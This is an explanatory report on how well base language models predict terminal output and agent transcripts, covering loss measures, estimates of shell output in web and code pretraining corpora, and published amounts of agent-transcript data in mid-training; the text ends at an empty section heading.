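# How well base language models predict tool outputs and agent transcripts

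## What does it mean for a base model to be informative about an agent transcript?

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each token that could come next. Tokens are the words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks that a tokenizer cuts text into. A base model is a language model that has been trained only to predict the next token across a very large body of text, before any training as an assistant or an agent.

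Developers turn a language model into an agent by having other software run the commands it writes and return the results as more text for it to continue from. Much of an agent's input is therefore text from other programs, such as shell output, replies from web services and error traces. How well a base model already predicts that text, and what it would do after reading it, affect how much an agent still has to learn. They also affect whether the base model can serve as a standard that keeps the agent's behaviour from drifting during later training.

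Suppose an agent is asked to repair a date parser, and the task description mentions a test file with four tests. The agent writes `pytest -q test_dates.py | tail -n 1`, which runs the tests with pytest, a Python testing program, and keeps only the last line of the output. The shell prints "1 failed, 3 passed in 0.12s". The agent then writes `cat test_dates.py` to read the test file.

An agent transcript is the full text of such a run, with the task, the actions and the environment's replies in order. Papers also call it a trajectory or rollout. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual layout for agents that work in a terminal: a system prompt, the task, and then alternating actions and observations. At each turn, the model samples an action based on everything before it. A harness, the program that links the model to the computer, extracts the command, runs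 it in a container and appends the terminal's output to the transcript. The tokens the model wrote (its reasoning, commands and tool calls) are called action tokens, and those the environment inserted are called observation tokens. In the example, the observation tokens are those of the summary line.

A language model assigns a probability to every token in a transcript, regardless of who wrote it. We can therefore score a base model on both the agent's actions and the tool outputs, even though agent training usually computes the loss, and any penalty for moving away from an earlier model, only on the action tokens.

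### Predicting the reply and choosing the next step

A base model can be informative about this transcript in two ways. It can predict the observation, which we can measure by the probability q(o | h, a) it assigns to the shell's actual reply o, given the history h and the command a. It can also predict the next command a′ once the reply is known, which we can assess by how sharply q(a′ | h, a, o) concentrates on a few commands and whether those commands are sensible.

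A prediction of the shell's output can be checked against the one line it printed. The agent's next command has no single correct answer, because opening the test file is reasonable, but so is opening the parser or running the tests again with a full traceback. A researcher can still compute the probability the model gave to the command in the transcript, but this measures how closely the base model matches the agent that wrote the transcript. If that agent was poor, a close match doesn't show that the model predicts good commands.

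Being good at predicting tool outputs doesn't necessarily make a model good at choosing actions, or vice versa. Programmers run tests because they can't predict the results, but most know what to do once they see them. A model could also predict that a test will fail without knowing how to fix the code. Shrivastava and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on action tokens alone raised their agents' success rates but barely changed how well the same models predicted terminal output.

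### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Let p be the distribution from which the next token really comes, and q the model's distribution. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(p) = Σ p(x) · log(1/p(x))

The sum runs over all possible tokens x. The entropy is zero when one token is certain, and log n when n tokens are equally likely. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base 2 logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The same formula applied to q gives the model's own entropy, which depends on the model's prediction but not on the token that follows.

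Cross-entropy brings in what follows. It is the average surprise of a model with distribution q when the tokens come from p:

H(p, q) = Σ p(x) · log(1/q(x))

Nobody knows p for real text, so researchers estimate the cross-entropy by averaging −log q over the tokens that actually came next. This average is also the loss that pretraining minimises.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q is from p:

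KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) · log(p(x)/q(x))

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. KL(p ‖ q) and KL(q ‖ p) generally differ. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) describes KL(p ‖ q) in terms of data compression, as the expected number of extra bits needed to encode events from p with a code designed for q. The formula can also compare two models instead of a model and the true distribution, and agent training uses it this way.

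One line of algebra connects the three. Since log(1/q) = log(1/p) + log(p/q), averaging both sides over tokens drawn from p gives

H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

Because log-probabilities add up along a sequence, the identity also holds for whole texts. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) uses this form, averaged per token. Cross-entropy can therefore be high because the text is inherently unpredictable or because the model predicts it less well than is possible.

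Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, call the KL term excess entropy and illustrate it with a classic ambiguous sentence, in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Human readers are certain that "they" refers to the councilmen, so the entropy of the answer is zero. A model that splits its probability evenly between councilmen and demonstrators has a loss of log 2, or 0.69 nats, all of which is excess. A model that gives even odds on the output of a program that prints the result of a fair coin toss has the same loss, but none of it is excess because the output itself has an entropy of 0.69 nats.

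The loss alone cannot separate the two cases, as Arora and Goyal point out. For ordinary text, researchers get a rough estimate from scaling laws, formulas fitted to the losses of many models. Arora and Goyal use L = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives about 1.86 nats per token, of which only 0.25 nats would shrink with more parameters and data. Reading the constant 1.61 as the entropy of text assumes that ever larger models would learn the distribution perfectly, and the constant changes with the tokenizer.

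### When is a tool's output noise?

Tool output can be uncertain given the transcript even when every program involved is deterministic. An experimenter who restores the container and reruns the command may get the same line every time, but this doesn't measure that uncertainty, because the model has only the transcript. Shrivastava and colleagues describe terminal output as a lossy projection of the container's state that leaves out most of the file system and the running processes. The relevant p is therefore the distribution of replies across all the container states that fit the transcript so far.

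Some output stays unpredictable even to a model that can see the full state. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) define entropy relative to an observer with limited computing time. Of the probabilistic programs that run within a time limit T, they choose the one with the smallest sum of length and expected loss on the data. That program's expected loss is the time-bounded entropy. Its length, which they call epiplexity, measures the structure that the observer can learn. A pseudorandom generator that stretches a k-bit seed into n bits has a Shannon entropy of at most k bits. They prove that its time-bounded entropy is almost n bits for any observer limited to polynomial time. Hashes are similarly unpredictable to a language model that cannot compute them itself. The paper lists hashes, randomly generated API keys and arbitrary flags in configuration files as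 text with almost nothing to learn.

A few unpredictable characters can add substantially to a model's total loss. When an agent commits code with the version-control program git, the output usually contains a short hash of seven hexadecimal digits. A model that predicts these digits no better than chance incurs a loss of 7 × ln 16, or about 19.4 nats, which is roughly twice the total loss for the whole test summary in the worked example below.

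*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses a much larger model to classify a small model's uncertainty about individual tokens. Where the small model is unsure of the next token and the large model is nearly certain, the small model's uncertainty counts as epistemic, meaning a lack of knowledge. Where both are unsure, it counts as aleatoric, meaning inherent in the text. Ahdritz and colleagues then trained linear classifiers to predict which case held from the small model's internal activations. The area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was above 0.9 on Wikipedia text and above 0.8 on code. They acknowledge that the method depends on what the large model knows, so gaps in its knowledge can be miscounted as aleatoric uncertainty. The method would also count uncertainty about a hash as aleatoric, which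 is probably the useful answer for an agent.

### The test summary, token by token

Suppose a tokenizer splits numbers into single digits and the opening "1" of the summary line is already printed, leaving twelve tokens. The losses in the following table are illustrative, not measured.

| Tokens | Number | Nats each | Probability of each | Total nats | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation, spaces and fixed wording | 8 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 1% |
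| "failed" | 1 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 8% |
| "3" | 1 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 4% |
| The two digits after the decimal point | 2 | 4.0 | 0.02 | 8.00 | 87% |

The total is 9.18 nats, a mean of 0.77 nats per token. The two timing digits account for 87% of the total, and without them the mean would be 0.12.

The first row contains formatting. In a longer reply, it would also include repeated text, such as the name of a file the agent just typed. The "3" is mostly arithmetic, since subtracting one from four tests leaves three unless pytest skipped some. The agent needs the word "failed", and the model's loss on it is 0.7 nats, about what it would get by guessing between two equally likely outcomes. That loss reflects the model's ignorance if the bug was visible in code the agent had already opened, or unpredictable noise if the test fails at random on half of its runs.

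The timing is mostly noise, but perhaps not entirely. A model that spread its probability evenly over ten digits would lose ln 10, or 2.3 nats, on each. A loss of 4.0 means the model put more probability on other digits, either because it predicts test durations poorly or because this run happened to take an unusual amount of time. With an even spread, the timing would still make up 80% of the total loss.

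The average loss over observation tokens is a poor guide to what a model has learned about its environment unless it is broken down by kind of token. Two improved models could have the same average, about 0.72, for different reasons. One raises its probability for "failed" from 0.50 to 0.90, which lowers the total loss by 0.6 nats. The other reduces the loss on each timing digit from 4.0 to 3.7, which also lowers the total by 0.6 nats. Only the first model has learned anything useful to an agent.

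Real data show the same unevenness. The 2025 paper *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* reports that both kinds of uncertainty vary greatly from one token to the next. Shrivastava and colleagues found similar unevenness within the observations. Their harness adds a stock warning when a command breaks the required format, and the model memorised these warnings within about 60 training steps. The actual terminal output, with its file names, test failures and byte counts, remained a useful training signal throughout.

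The timing "0.12s" is a placeholder in pytest's published examples. The Makefile for pytest's documentation, a copy of which is in Debian's source archive, replaces timings of this form with "in 0.12s" so that the examples do not change at every build. A model whose training text included those pages could predict 0.12 far more easily than any timing from a real run. Tests of prediction on familiar tools need to account for this, since a model that is recalling a manual can appear to know how programs behave.

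Per-token averages also depend on the tokenizer, because a tokenizer with longer tokens spreads the same loss over fewer of them. Bits per byte removes that dependence:

bits per byte = total loss in nats / (ln 2 × length in bytes)

The twelve tokens take up 26 bytes, so 9.18 nats comes to 0.51 bits per byte. For comparison, *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) puts the entropy of a sample of general text at about 0.71 bits per byte. It also reports KL divergences of around 0.1 bits per byte between models that differed only in their random seed, and a median of 0.40 between a model before and after fine-tuning.

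### Sharpness and calibration

The natural first measure for the next action is the entropy of the model's own predictions. Suppose that after the test summary a model gives 0.60 to opening the test file, 0.25 to opening the parser and 0.15 to running the tests again. Its entropy over these actions is 0.94 nats, equivalent to an even choice among about two and a half options. A model that gives 0.98 to deleting the test file has a much lower entropy, near 0.1, even though deleting the file is a terrible choice. Entropy measures only how concentrated the probabilities are, so checking whether the actions make sense requires a separate test, such as executing them. Entropy over tokens also differs slightly from entropy over actions. `cat`, `less` and `head` can all open the same file, so a model may split its probability among these commands even when nearly all of it goes to opening that file.

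Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a model is calibrated, then among all the tokens to which it gives probability r, a fraction r really do come next:

Pr(x comes next | q(x) = r) = r

Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, and it does not require them to be sharp. If 30% of test runs fail, a model that assigns every run a 30% chance of failure is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which runs will fail.

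*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) applies a related idea to longer texts. A model is entropy calibrated when its entropy over the text it generates equals its loss on real text, H(q) = H(p, q). An overconfident model has lower entropy than loss and tends to generate repetitive text, while an underconfident model has higher entropy than loss and tends to become incoherent. Comparing the two quantities can reveal miscalibration that entropy alone would miss. For example, a model that assigns probability 0.99 to "passed" and 0.01 to "failed" has an entropy of only 0.06 nats, but its loss is 4.6 nats whenever the test fails.

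### Training stages, and two meanings of "base"

Pretraining is next-token prediction on a massive and varied body of text. Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more selective mixture, often with more code, mathematics and instruction-formatted text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. *OctoThinker* (2025) places mid-training between the two in the data and computing power it requires, and tentatively traces the name to an OpenAI job advertisement from mid-2024.

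Post-training is the training that comes after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on example transcripts, which raises the probability of the tokens included in the loss. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, and a reward determines which behaviour to strengthen. A common method, GRPO, compares the rewards of several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. For example, Shrivastava and colleagues ran 16 attempts per task and gave each attempt a reward of 1 if the task's final tests passed and 0 otherwise.

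These labels are loose in practice. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes three stages of training for Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models, and calls all three pre-training. The first stage used over 30 trillion tokens of general text. The second used about 5 trillion tokens of higher-quality data, with a larger share of science, code, reasoning and synthetic data, and the learning rate decayed faster. Other developers would probably call this second stage mid-training. The third taught the models to handle longer texts. A "base model" from such a family has therefore already been trained on a good deal of selected material.

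Papers also use "base" to mean whatever model an experiment began with. Shrivastava and colleagues, for example, refer to a "base" Qwen3-8B. Hugging Face's *Qwen3-8B* page lists its training stage as pretraining and post-training, and names Qwen3-8B-Base as the model it came from. Qwen3-8B-Base had only pretraining, according to Hugging Face's *Qwen3-8B-Base* page. Qwen3-8B is better described as a starting checkpoint. Because it had already been post-trained, its scores on terminal output are weak evidence about what pretraining alone provides.

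## How much shell output, API data and execution tracing is in ordinary pretraining text?

Base models see tool output mostly in web pages and public code repositories. No one has published a count of the tool-output tokens in these sources. The closest available measure, a count of web documents that show someone working at a command line, suggests that between one in 3,000 and one in 800 do. Code corpora probably contain proportionally more tool output, mainly in notebooks saved with their results and in discussions of bugs. There is no count for API responses or execution traces.

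### Terminal sessions on web pages

The web count comes from AdaMLLab's *WebTerminal*, a dataset meant to give command-line text extra weight during pretraining. AdaMLLab drew it from deduplicated copies of FineWeb and DCLM, two large open corpora built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

The first filter discards any document without an obvious sign of the command line, such as a dollar sign, `sudo` or `pip install`. It then gives each remaining document points for five kinds of evidence. A shell prompt or a typical phrase of program output, such as "successfully installed", earns two points, and the name of a known command earns one. Code blocks and indented passages also earn points, and each kind has a cap. The filter keeps documents with at least five of a possible 34 points, a total of 61.3 million documents with 359 billion tokens.

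AdaMLLab estimates that only about 15% of this set is terminal content. The scoring ignores context, so it counts `find`, `make` and `cat` as commands even in ordinary English, and it can count a price in dollars as a shell prompt. A web page that contains those three words and a price could reach five points, which is the exact score of nearly two-thirds of the documents.

The second, structural filter requires a dollar sign directly before a known command, as in `$ git`, which alone removes about 87% of the documents. It then checks for a terminal pattern, such as a prompt followed by a command, a Python error trace or a listing of file permissions. Finally, it scores the patterns again, with three points for a command prompt at the start of a line and one for an installation message, and keeps documents with at least three points. This leaves 2.33 million documents with 4.6 billion tokens,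 or 3.8% of the larger set. AdaMLLab puts their terminal content at about 98%.

The source corpora are far larger. Salesforce's *fineweb_deduplicated* has 6.43 billion documents and Zyphra's *dclm-dedup* has 615 million. Salesforce reports that removing exact duplicates cut FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to 5 trillion. *Zyda-2* (Tokpanov, Glorioso and colleagues, 2024) reports that DCLM has 3.85 trillion tokens and that about 80% of it is internal duplicates, so the deduplicated copy should have roughly 0.8 trillion. The token shares below are approximate, partly because these counts use different tokenizers.

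| Set | Documents | Share of documents | Tokens | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both source corpora | 7.05 billion | 100% | about 5.8 trillion | 100% |
| Kept by the keyword filter | 61.3 million | 0.87% | 359 billion | 6.2% |
| Terminal content implied by the 15% estimate | about 9.2 million | 0.13% | 18 to 54 billion | 0.3% to 0.9% |
| Kept by the structural filter | 2.33 million | 0.033% | 4.6 billion | 0.08% |

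The third row is an inference from AdaMLLab's estimate. If 15% of the documents in the larger set have terminal content, that is about 9.2 million documents, and the structural filter finds only a quarter of them. The true number could be higher, because AdaMLLab's noise estimate of 84% to 86% covers only the low-scoring documents, which make up 93% of the set. If all the others were genuine, the total would be close to 13 million. The token range in the third row depends on whether the extra documents are as long as those in the strict set, about 2,000 tokens each, or whether the 15% applies to tokens directly.

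The structural filter probably misses so much because it mostly looks for prompts and commands. A page that quotes only a test summary, such as "1 failed, 3 passed in 0.12s", matches none of the patterns AdaMLLab lists. The keyword filter would probably miss it too, so even the larger estimate leaves out some pages that show output without the command that produced it.

Some documents are also counted twice. AdaMLLab removed documents with identical text across the two sources and found only 1,168. Tokpanov and colleagues looked for near-duplicates and removed 13% of DCLM's tokens because they overlapped with an educational subset of FineWeb. Text in the two corpora was extracted from web pages with different software, so the same page often comes out slightly differently and an exact comparison misses the duplicate. Double counting inflates the number of terminal documents but affects their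 share less, because the source corpora contain the same kind of duplicates.

### A page about the terminal is mostly not terminal output

All these figures count whole documents. A single line beginning with `$ git clone` is enough for a page to meet the structural filter's threshold, even if the rest is prose and the page contains no output. The 4.6 billion tokens therefore include explanations, commands, reader comments and any other text on those pages.

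We don't know how much of the text in terminal documents is actual output. If it were a tenth, which is only a guess, output would make up between 0.03% and 0.09% of the two corpora, using the larger estimate of terminal documents. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens of similar text, the size of the first stage of Qwen3's pretraining, would still get 9 to 28 billion tokens of terminal output. That is probably enough to learn how common programs format their output. It is less clear that it is enough for rare programs, because popular commands such as `git` and `pip` presumably make up much of the total.

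Terminal documents seem to be several times rarer on the web than mathematics and at least twenty times rarer than pages related to code. *Seed-Coder* (2025) identified about 3% of Common Crawl as possibly related to code, and *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) puts mathematics at under 0.5%. The comparison is loose because Common Crawl is less filtered than FineWeb and DCLM.

Figures like these are available only for open corpora. Developers of the strongest models publish little about their pretraining text, and *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* notes that the data strategies behind leading terminal agents are also largely undisclosed. The share of command-line text in a closed model's training data may be much higher, since a developer could easily select for it, as AdaMLLab did.

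### What cleaning removes

Web corpora probably contain a smaller share of machine text than the web itself, because the rules developers use to clean them penalise many features that distinguish logs from prose.

Web pages first lose content when software extracts plain text from their HTML. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same Common Crawl pages through three popular extractors and then applied identical filters. Of the pages that passed the filters with at least one extractor, 61% passed with only one. One extractor, jusText, looks for full sentences and generally deletes tables. When the training pages were selected for their code blocks, models trained on jusText's output scored up to 3.6 percentage points lower on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, than models trained on the other extractors' output. Terminal sessions on web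 pages are usually in code blocks, so they are likely to be damaged in a similar way, although Li and colleagues did not test this.

The next losses come from rules about the shape of the text. Suppose a page consists of an installation log and nothing else. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe three rules that they devised for FineWeb, and the log could fail any of them:

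- They drop documents in which no more than 12% of lines end with punctuation, and few log lines do. This rule removed 10.1% of tokens in their tests.
- They drop documents in which repeated lines make up at least 10% of the characters, as they would if the same warning appeared again and again. This removed 12.5%.
- They drop documents in which at least 67% of lines are shorter than 30 characters, as in many file listings. This removed 3.7%.

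Together the three rules removed about 22% of tokens. Most of that was presumably menus, advertisements and keyword lists, but Penedo and colleagues do not report how much was program output. The same log would probably survive in the middle of a long tutorial, because the surrounding prose would keep the page within the limits. The rules are therefore more likely to keep output that comes with an explanation.

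Most web services reply in JSON, but FineWeb should have almost no pages that show a JSON object. Every such object begins with a curly bracket, and FineWeb inherited a rule from an older corpus, C4, that drops any document containing one. The rule also removes pages with C, Java or JavaScript code, and many with shell scripts, though it removed only 2.8% of tokens when Penedo and colleagues tested it. FineWeb supplied 91% of the documents in WebTerminal's sources, so the terminal count already reflects this loss.

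Penedo and colleagues chose their rules by training models of 1.7 billion parameters on about 28 billion tokens of differently filtered text and comparing the models' scores on tests of common sense and general knowledge. The three rules above raised the average score by about one percentage point. None of the tests involves reading program output, so the experiments don't show whether these rules help or hurt a model that will later work as an agent.

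DCLM relies more on a classifier. According to *Essential-Web v1.0*, DCLM's developers trained the classifier on instruction-style text and posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, then kept the highest-scoring 10% of documents. A page that explains a command is closer to that training material than a page of raw output. According to DCLM's documentation, the dataset is not intended for code or mathematics.

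More recent corpora use similar rules. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes filters for an open model's training data that drop documents that are very long, repetitive, or contain few letters and digits. The filters also cut lines with too many numerals, which could remove timing tables and detailed file listings. Together, the heuristic steps removed 76% of the pool. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) goes further and classes programming code and metadata as low-quality content, along with navigation menus and copyright notices.

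Stricter filtering doesn't always reduce technical text, however. FineWeb-Edu is a 1.3-trillion-token subset of FineWeb that Penedo and colleagues selected for educational value. Models trained on it predicted text in 100 programming languages better than models trained on FineWeb, perhaps because programming tutorials count as educational.

These filters also score text by how it looks, regardless of where it came from. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that FineWeb contains a page of nonsense from a program designed to trap web crawlers in an endless maze of random text. FineWeb's language filter rated the page as English with a confidence of 0.985. FineWeb retains only about 3% of the archived pages from such mazes, but nonsense sentences generated by a program can still be more likely to enter a corpus than a correct table of numbers printed by one.

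### Notebooks, issues and data files in code corpora

Code corpora are more likely to contain this kind of text, since programmers often store or paste the output of their programs. The best documented example is the training data for StarCoder2, a family of open code models. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists the components of this data, which total 913 billion unique tokens for the largest model. Files from code repositories make up 775 billion of those tokens, and the components most likely to contain program output are much smaller.

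| Component | Tokens | Share of total | Program output it may contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jupyter notebooks with outputs | 14.7 billion | 1.6% | Printed values, tables, error traces |
| GitHub issues | 11.1 billion | 1.2% | Pasted logs and error messages |
| Stack Overflow | 10.3 billion | 1.1% | Error messages, short terminal sessions |
| Compiler intermediate code | 6 billion | 0.7% | Compilers' translations of source code |
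| Documentation | 1.6 billion | 0.2% | Example commands and API responses |

The notebooks are the closest match to an agent transcript. A Jupyter notebook is a document in which a programmer runs code in separate cells and sees each cell's output below it. Lozhkov and colleagues kept the order of text, code and output in 4.6 million notebooks, so a model trained on them must repeatedly predict what code will print. They also marked where code printed nothing, which teaches a model that some commands have no output. But they merged consecutive code cells and kept only the last output, which removed many intermediate outputs.

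The dataset also has 16.3 billion tokens of notebooks converted to plain scripts, which contain code but no outputs. Notebooks from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, came without outputs. For 8.6% of these, Lozhkov and colleagues downloaded the data the notebook used and added a summary of its columns and four sample rows, in effect creating the missing output.

GitHub issues are the most likely place to find long logs, because people paste them into bug reports. Lozhkov and colleagues shortened long comments to 100 lines by cutting the middle and keeping the last 20 lines. This is a sensible way to save space, because error messages often come at the end, but the training data then doesn't show how a long log develops. They also removed bot comments, which include many automated test reports. From Stack Overflow, they dropped every question with fewer than three answers, which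 probably removed many of the more obscure errors.

The compiler component is unusual because Lozhkov and colleagues produced it by running programs. They compiled about 4 million solutions to programming problems into an intermediate code that compilers use internally, and paired that code with the source. The intermediate code is real program output, but agents seldom need to read it.

The notebooks, issues and Stack Overflow posts make up 3.9% of the training set. Only part of that text is output, and no one has measured how much. The repository files add some more output, since README files often include an example session. The repository files also include 13.5 gigabytes of shell scripts, which are useful for learning commands but don't show their output.

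An older version of the data had a larger share of issues, about 6%. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a recent model that still uses some of that version, lists its contents as 783 GB of code, 54 GB of issues, 13 GB of notebooks and 32 GB of commits. The 6% is a share of bytes rather than tokens, so it is only roughly comparable with the table.

The StarCoder2 data excludes most log files that programmers have saved in their repositories. Of the files classified as plain text, Lozhkov and colleagues kept only lists of software requirements and files with names such as "readme", "notes" or "todo". They removed text, JSON and YAML files longer than 512 lines, explicitly to limit repeated tokens. They also removed files in which under a quarter of the characters are letters, then cut data formats such as JSON, XML and YAML to 8 gigabytes. These choices are reasonable for code completion, since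 a model learns little about programming from a large data file, but an agent will have to read many such files.

### API responses and execution traces

No published count exists for API responses in any of these corpora, and the available categories are too broad to provide one. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorts web pages into 24 formats, but it groups JSON files with tables, dictionaries and film databases, and API documentation with source code and README files. It has no separate category for terminal output or logs.

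The cleaning rules suggest that web text, at least in FineWeb, contains little of this material. Code corpora still have documentation with example responses, test data in JSON and issue threads with pasted server replies. But even there, Lozhkov and colleagues kept only 10% of JSON and YAML files in pull requests when the file path contained words such as "output", "swagger" or "openapi" (the last two are names for standard descriptions of web APIs).

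There is no count of execution traces either. The term can mean the error trace Python prints when a program crashes, or a full record of which lines ran and what values the variables had at each step. Error traces are common in bug reports and on Stack Overflow. WebTerminal's structural filter gives points for them, but AdaMLLab does not report how many documents have one. Full records are probably much rarer, because programmers usually view them in a debugger without saving them. Lozhkov and colleagues list the components of StarCoder2's training data, and none consists of full records. A base model's training text mostly shows a program and its final output, so the model has to infer the intermediate steps.

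### How this text differs from an agent's working context

Increasing the share of terminal text in pretraining data would not by itself give a base model many examples of the situations an agent encounters. Someone who writes a tutorial usually runs the commands, deletes the mistakes and shows the few lines of output that matter. In the date parser example, a tutorial would show one failing test, the repair and a passing test. An agent might open three irrelevant files first, try a repair that breaks a second test, and run the tests six times.

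*daVinci-Dev* (2026), a paper on training software agents, argues that a merged change on GitHub shows which files a programmer edited, but not how they found those files or which test results led them to revise their work. Its claim that training data usually contains only the successful final state is too strong for issues and Stack Overflow, where most threads start with something that went wrong. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using this material as a source for terminal exercises in mid-training, and cites its quoting mistakes and odd system configurations as useful. But an issue thread normally shows one failure followed by another person's advice, and rarely includes the next ten commands and their results.

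Recordings of real terminal sessions would be closer, but few are public. *TerminalWorld* (2026) collected 80,870 from asciinema, a site where people share such recordings, to build tasks for testing agents. Filtering left 9,492. It removed, among other recordings, very short sessions and sessions in which someone only looked around with commands like `ls` and `cat`. This makes sense for test tasks, which need a clear goal, but an agent repairing unfamiliar code also has to begin by looking around.

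Pretraining text also differs from agent transcripts in length. Documents in WebTerminal's strict set average about 2,000 tokens, including the prose. Lozhkov and colleagues trained StarCoder2 on sequences of 4,000 tokens for most of its pretraining, then on sequences of 16,000. An agent can easily exceed these lengths by installing packages or running a large test suite. *A Self-Evolving Framework for Efficient Terminal Agents via Observational Context Compression* (2026) lists pip, apt, make, pytest, git and docker as commands with long output, and describes a method for shortening that output before the agent reads it. Tutorials that use these commands usually show only a few lines of the output.

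Much of what agents read comes from private systems. A company's internal services, error codes and test names do not appear in public text, so a base model can only recognise the general format and must learn the rest from the transcript. Public logs are also missing some details. Lozhkov and colleagues masked passwords, keys, usernames and IP addresses in code and issues, and FineWeb anonymises email and public IP addresses. This is necessary for privacy, but it leaves placeholders in some of the positions where an agent will find real values.

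## How many agent transcripts are added before post-training?

Since 2025, several developers have added agent transcripts to mid-training, so their base models no longer depend on web pages and notebooks for examples of tool output. The published amounts range from about 74,000 to 3 million transcripts. For a base model released in 2026, the transcripts may contain as much tool output as all the other training text. Outsiders cannot check this for most models because few developers publish the amount of transcript data. Even fewer say whether tool outputs counted towards the training loss.

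### Published amounts

Meta's Code World Model, an open model with 32 billion parameters, has the highest count. *CWM* (FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) reports that its training data included 3 million transcripts of a Llama or Qwen model working on software tasks from 3,150 code repositories. Meta used them in a mid-training stage of 5 trillion tokens. About 30% of that stage, or 1.5 trillion tokens including repeats, was data made to teach the model what programs do when they run. This data included the transcripts, and the rest was mostly line-by-line records of Python programs and their variables, taken from over 120 million functions.

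Meta does not report how many tokens the transcripts contain. If they were as long as the real runs in *daVinci-Dev*, which average about 42,000 tokens, they would total roughly 126 billion tokens. Meta trained the model to predict both the agent's actions and the environment's replies, but left a random half of the replies out of the loss because they were too similar to one another.

*No Second Run* (2026), by SII and Xinxu AI, describes a 30-billion-parameter model, 801-30B-A3B, and a project to produce hundreds of billions of tokens of agent transcripts. So far the project has 1.1 million transcripts of software work, which average 91,000 tokens and total just over 100 billion. Transcripts from other sources bring the collection to 134 billion tokens.

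The model was probably trained on far less than that. The training recipe includes transcripts only in its last stage, where they make up 15% of 200 billion tokens. That is about 30 billion tokens, equivalent to some 330,000 transcripts of average length, or 0.25% of the 11.8 trillion tokens in the whole run.

*IQuest-Q1* (2026), by IQuest Research, reports the number of tasks, not transcripts. The developers built over a million software tasks and ran an agent once on each. They kept the valid, complete transcripts for mid-training but don't report how many. They set the loss mask token by token, rather than by who wrote the text, and don't say whether tool outputs count toward the loss. They measure bits per byte on held-out transcripts during training, which suggests that they treat predicting transcripts as a goal in its own right.

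Counting transcripts can also overstate how much interaction a model was trained on. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), an open recipe for mid-training, uses 39.4 billion tokens of transcripts. In an early snapshot of 859,176 transcripts, the agent took only one turn in 17% of them and ten or fewer in 54%. Repairing even a small bug can easily take more than ten turns.

The daVinci-Dev models were trained on far fewer transcripts from real runs, about 74,000, totaling 3.1 billion tokens. Their developers applied no loss mask during mid-training, so the models learned to predict tool outputs as well as actions. The developers then masked tool outputs during supervised fine-tuning.

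Alibaba's AgentFounder, a web research model, has the largest token total. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on about 200 billion tokens, then on another 100 billion with longer contexts. One experiment reached 315 billion tokens. These totals are not comparable with the others because the training data also included web pages, Wikipedia and reasoning exercises. Su and colleagues describe the ordinary next-token loss and do not mention masking.

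| Model | Amount | Where the tool outputs came from | Observation tokens in the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code World Model | 3 million transcripts | Real runs | About half |
| 801-30B-A3B | 134 billion tokens collected, about 30 billion used | Mostly real runs | Not stated |
| IQuest-Q1 | One run on each of over 1 million tasks, before filtering | Real runs | Not stated |
| daVinci-Dev | 3.1 billion tokens | Real runs | Yes |
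| daVinci-Dev | 68.6 billion tokens | Rebuilt from code changes | Yes |
| AgentFounder | Up to 315 billion tokens of mixed data | Some real, some missing | Apparently yes |

### How much of a transcript is tool output?

The agent writes less than half of the text in a transcript. *TrajLong* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a mask that limits the loss to the agent's reasoning, tool calls and answers. These made up 22.5% of the tokens in coding transcripts and 9.8% in search transcripts. The rest were observations, system prompts and task descriptions.

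If the transcripts used for 801-30B-A3B have the same proportions as the coding transcripts, about 23 billion of the 30 billion tokens are prompts and observations. A small late stage of training can therefore supply about as many of these tokens as there are tokens of terminal output in 30 trillion tokens of web text, where the earlier estimate was 9 to 28 billion. The two kinds of text differ, though, because much of the 23 billion tokens is probably ordinary code. When an agent opens a source file, the file's contents count as an observation.

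Peng and colleagues also compared training with and without the mask. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on 10 billion tokens of transcripts mixed with 30 billion tokens of other text, then gave each copy the same supervised fine-tuning. The copy trained without the mask did better on six of seven tests, mostly by small margins. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real bugs in Python projects, it solved 53.6% of tasks, against 53.2% for the masked copy. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, it solved 35.9%, against 33.9% for the masked copy.

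Both copies processed the same number of tokens, so the masked copy had far fewer to learn from. The result shows that tool outputs are worth including when they are already in the context, but not that a model learns as much from a token of tool output as from a token of action.

### How developers produce transcripts at scale

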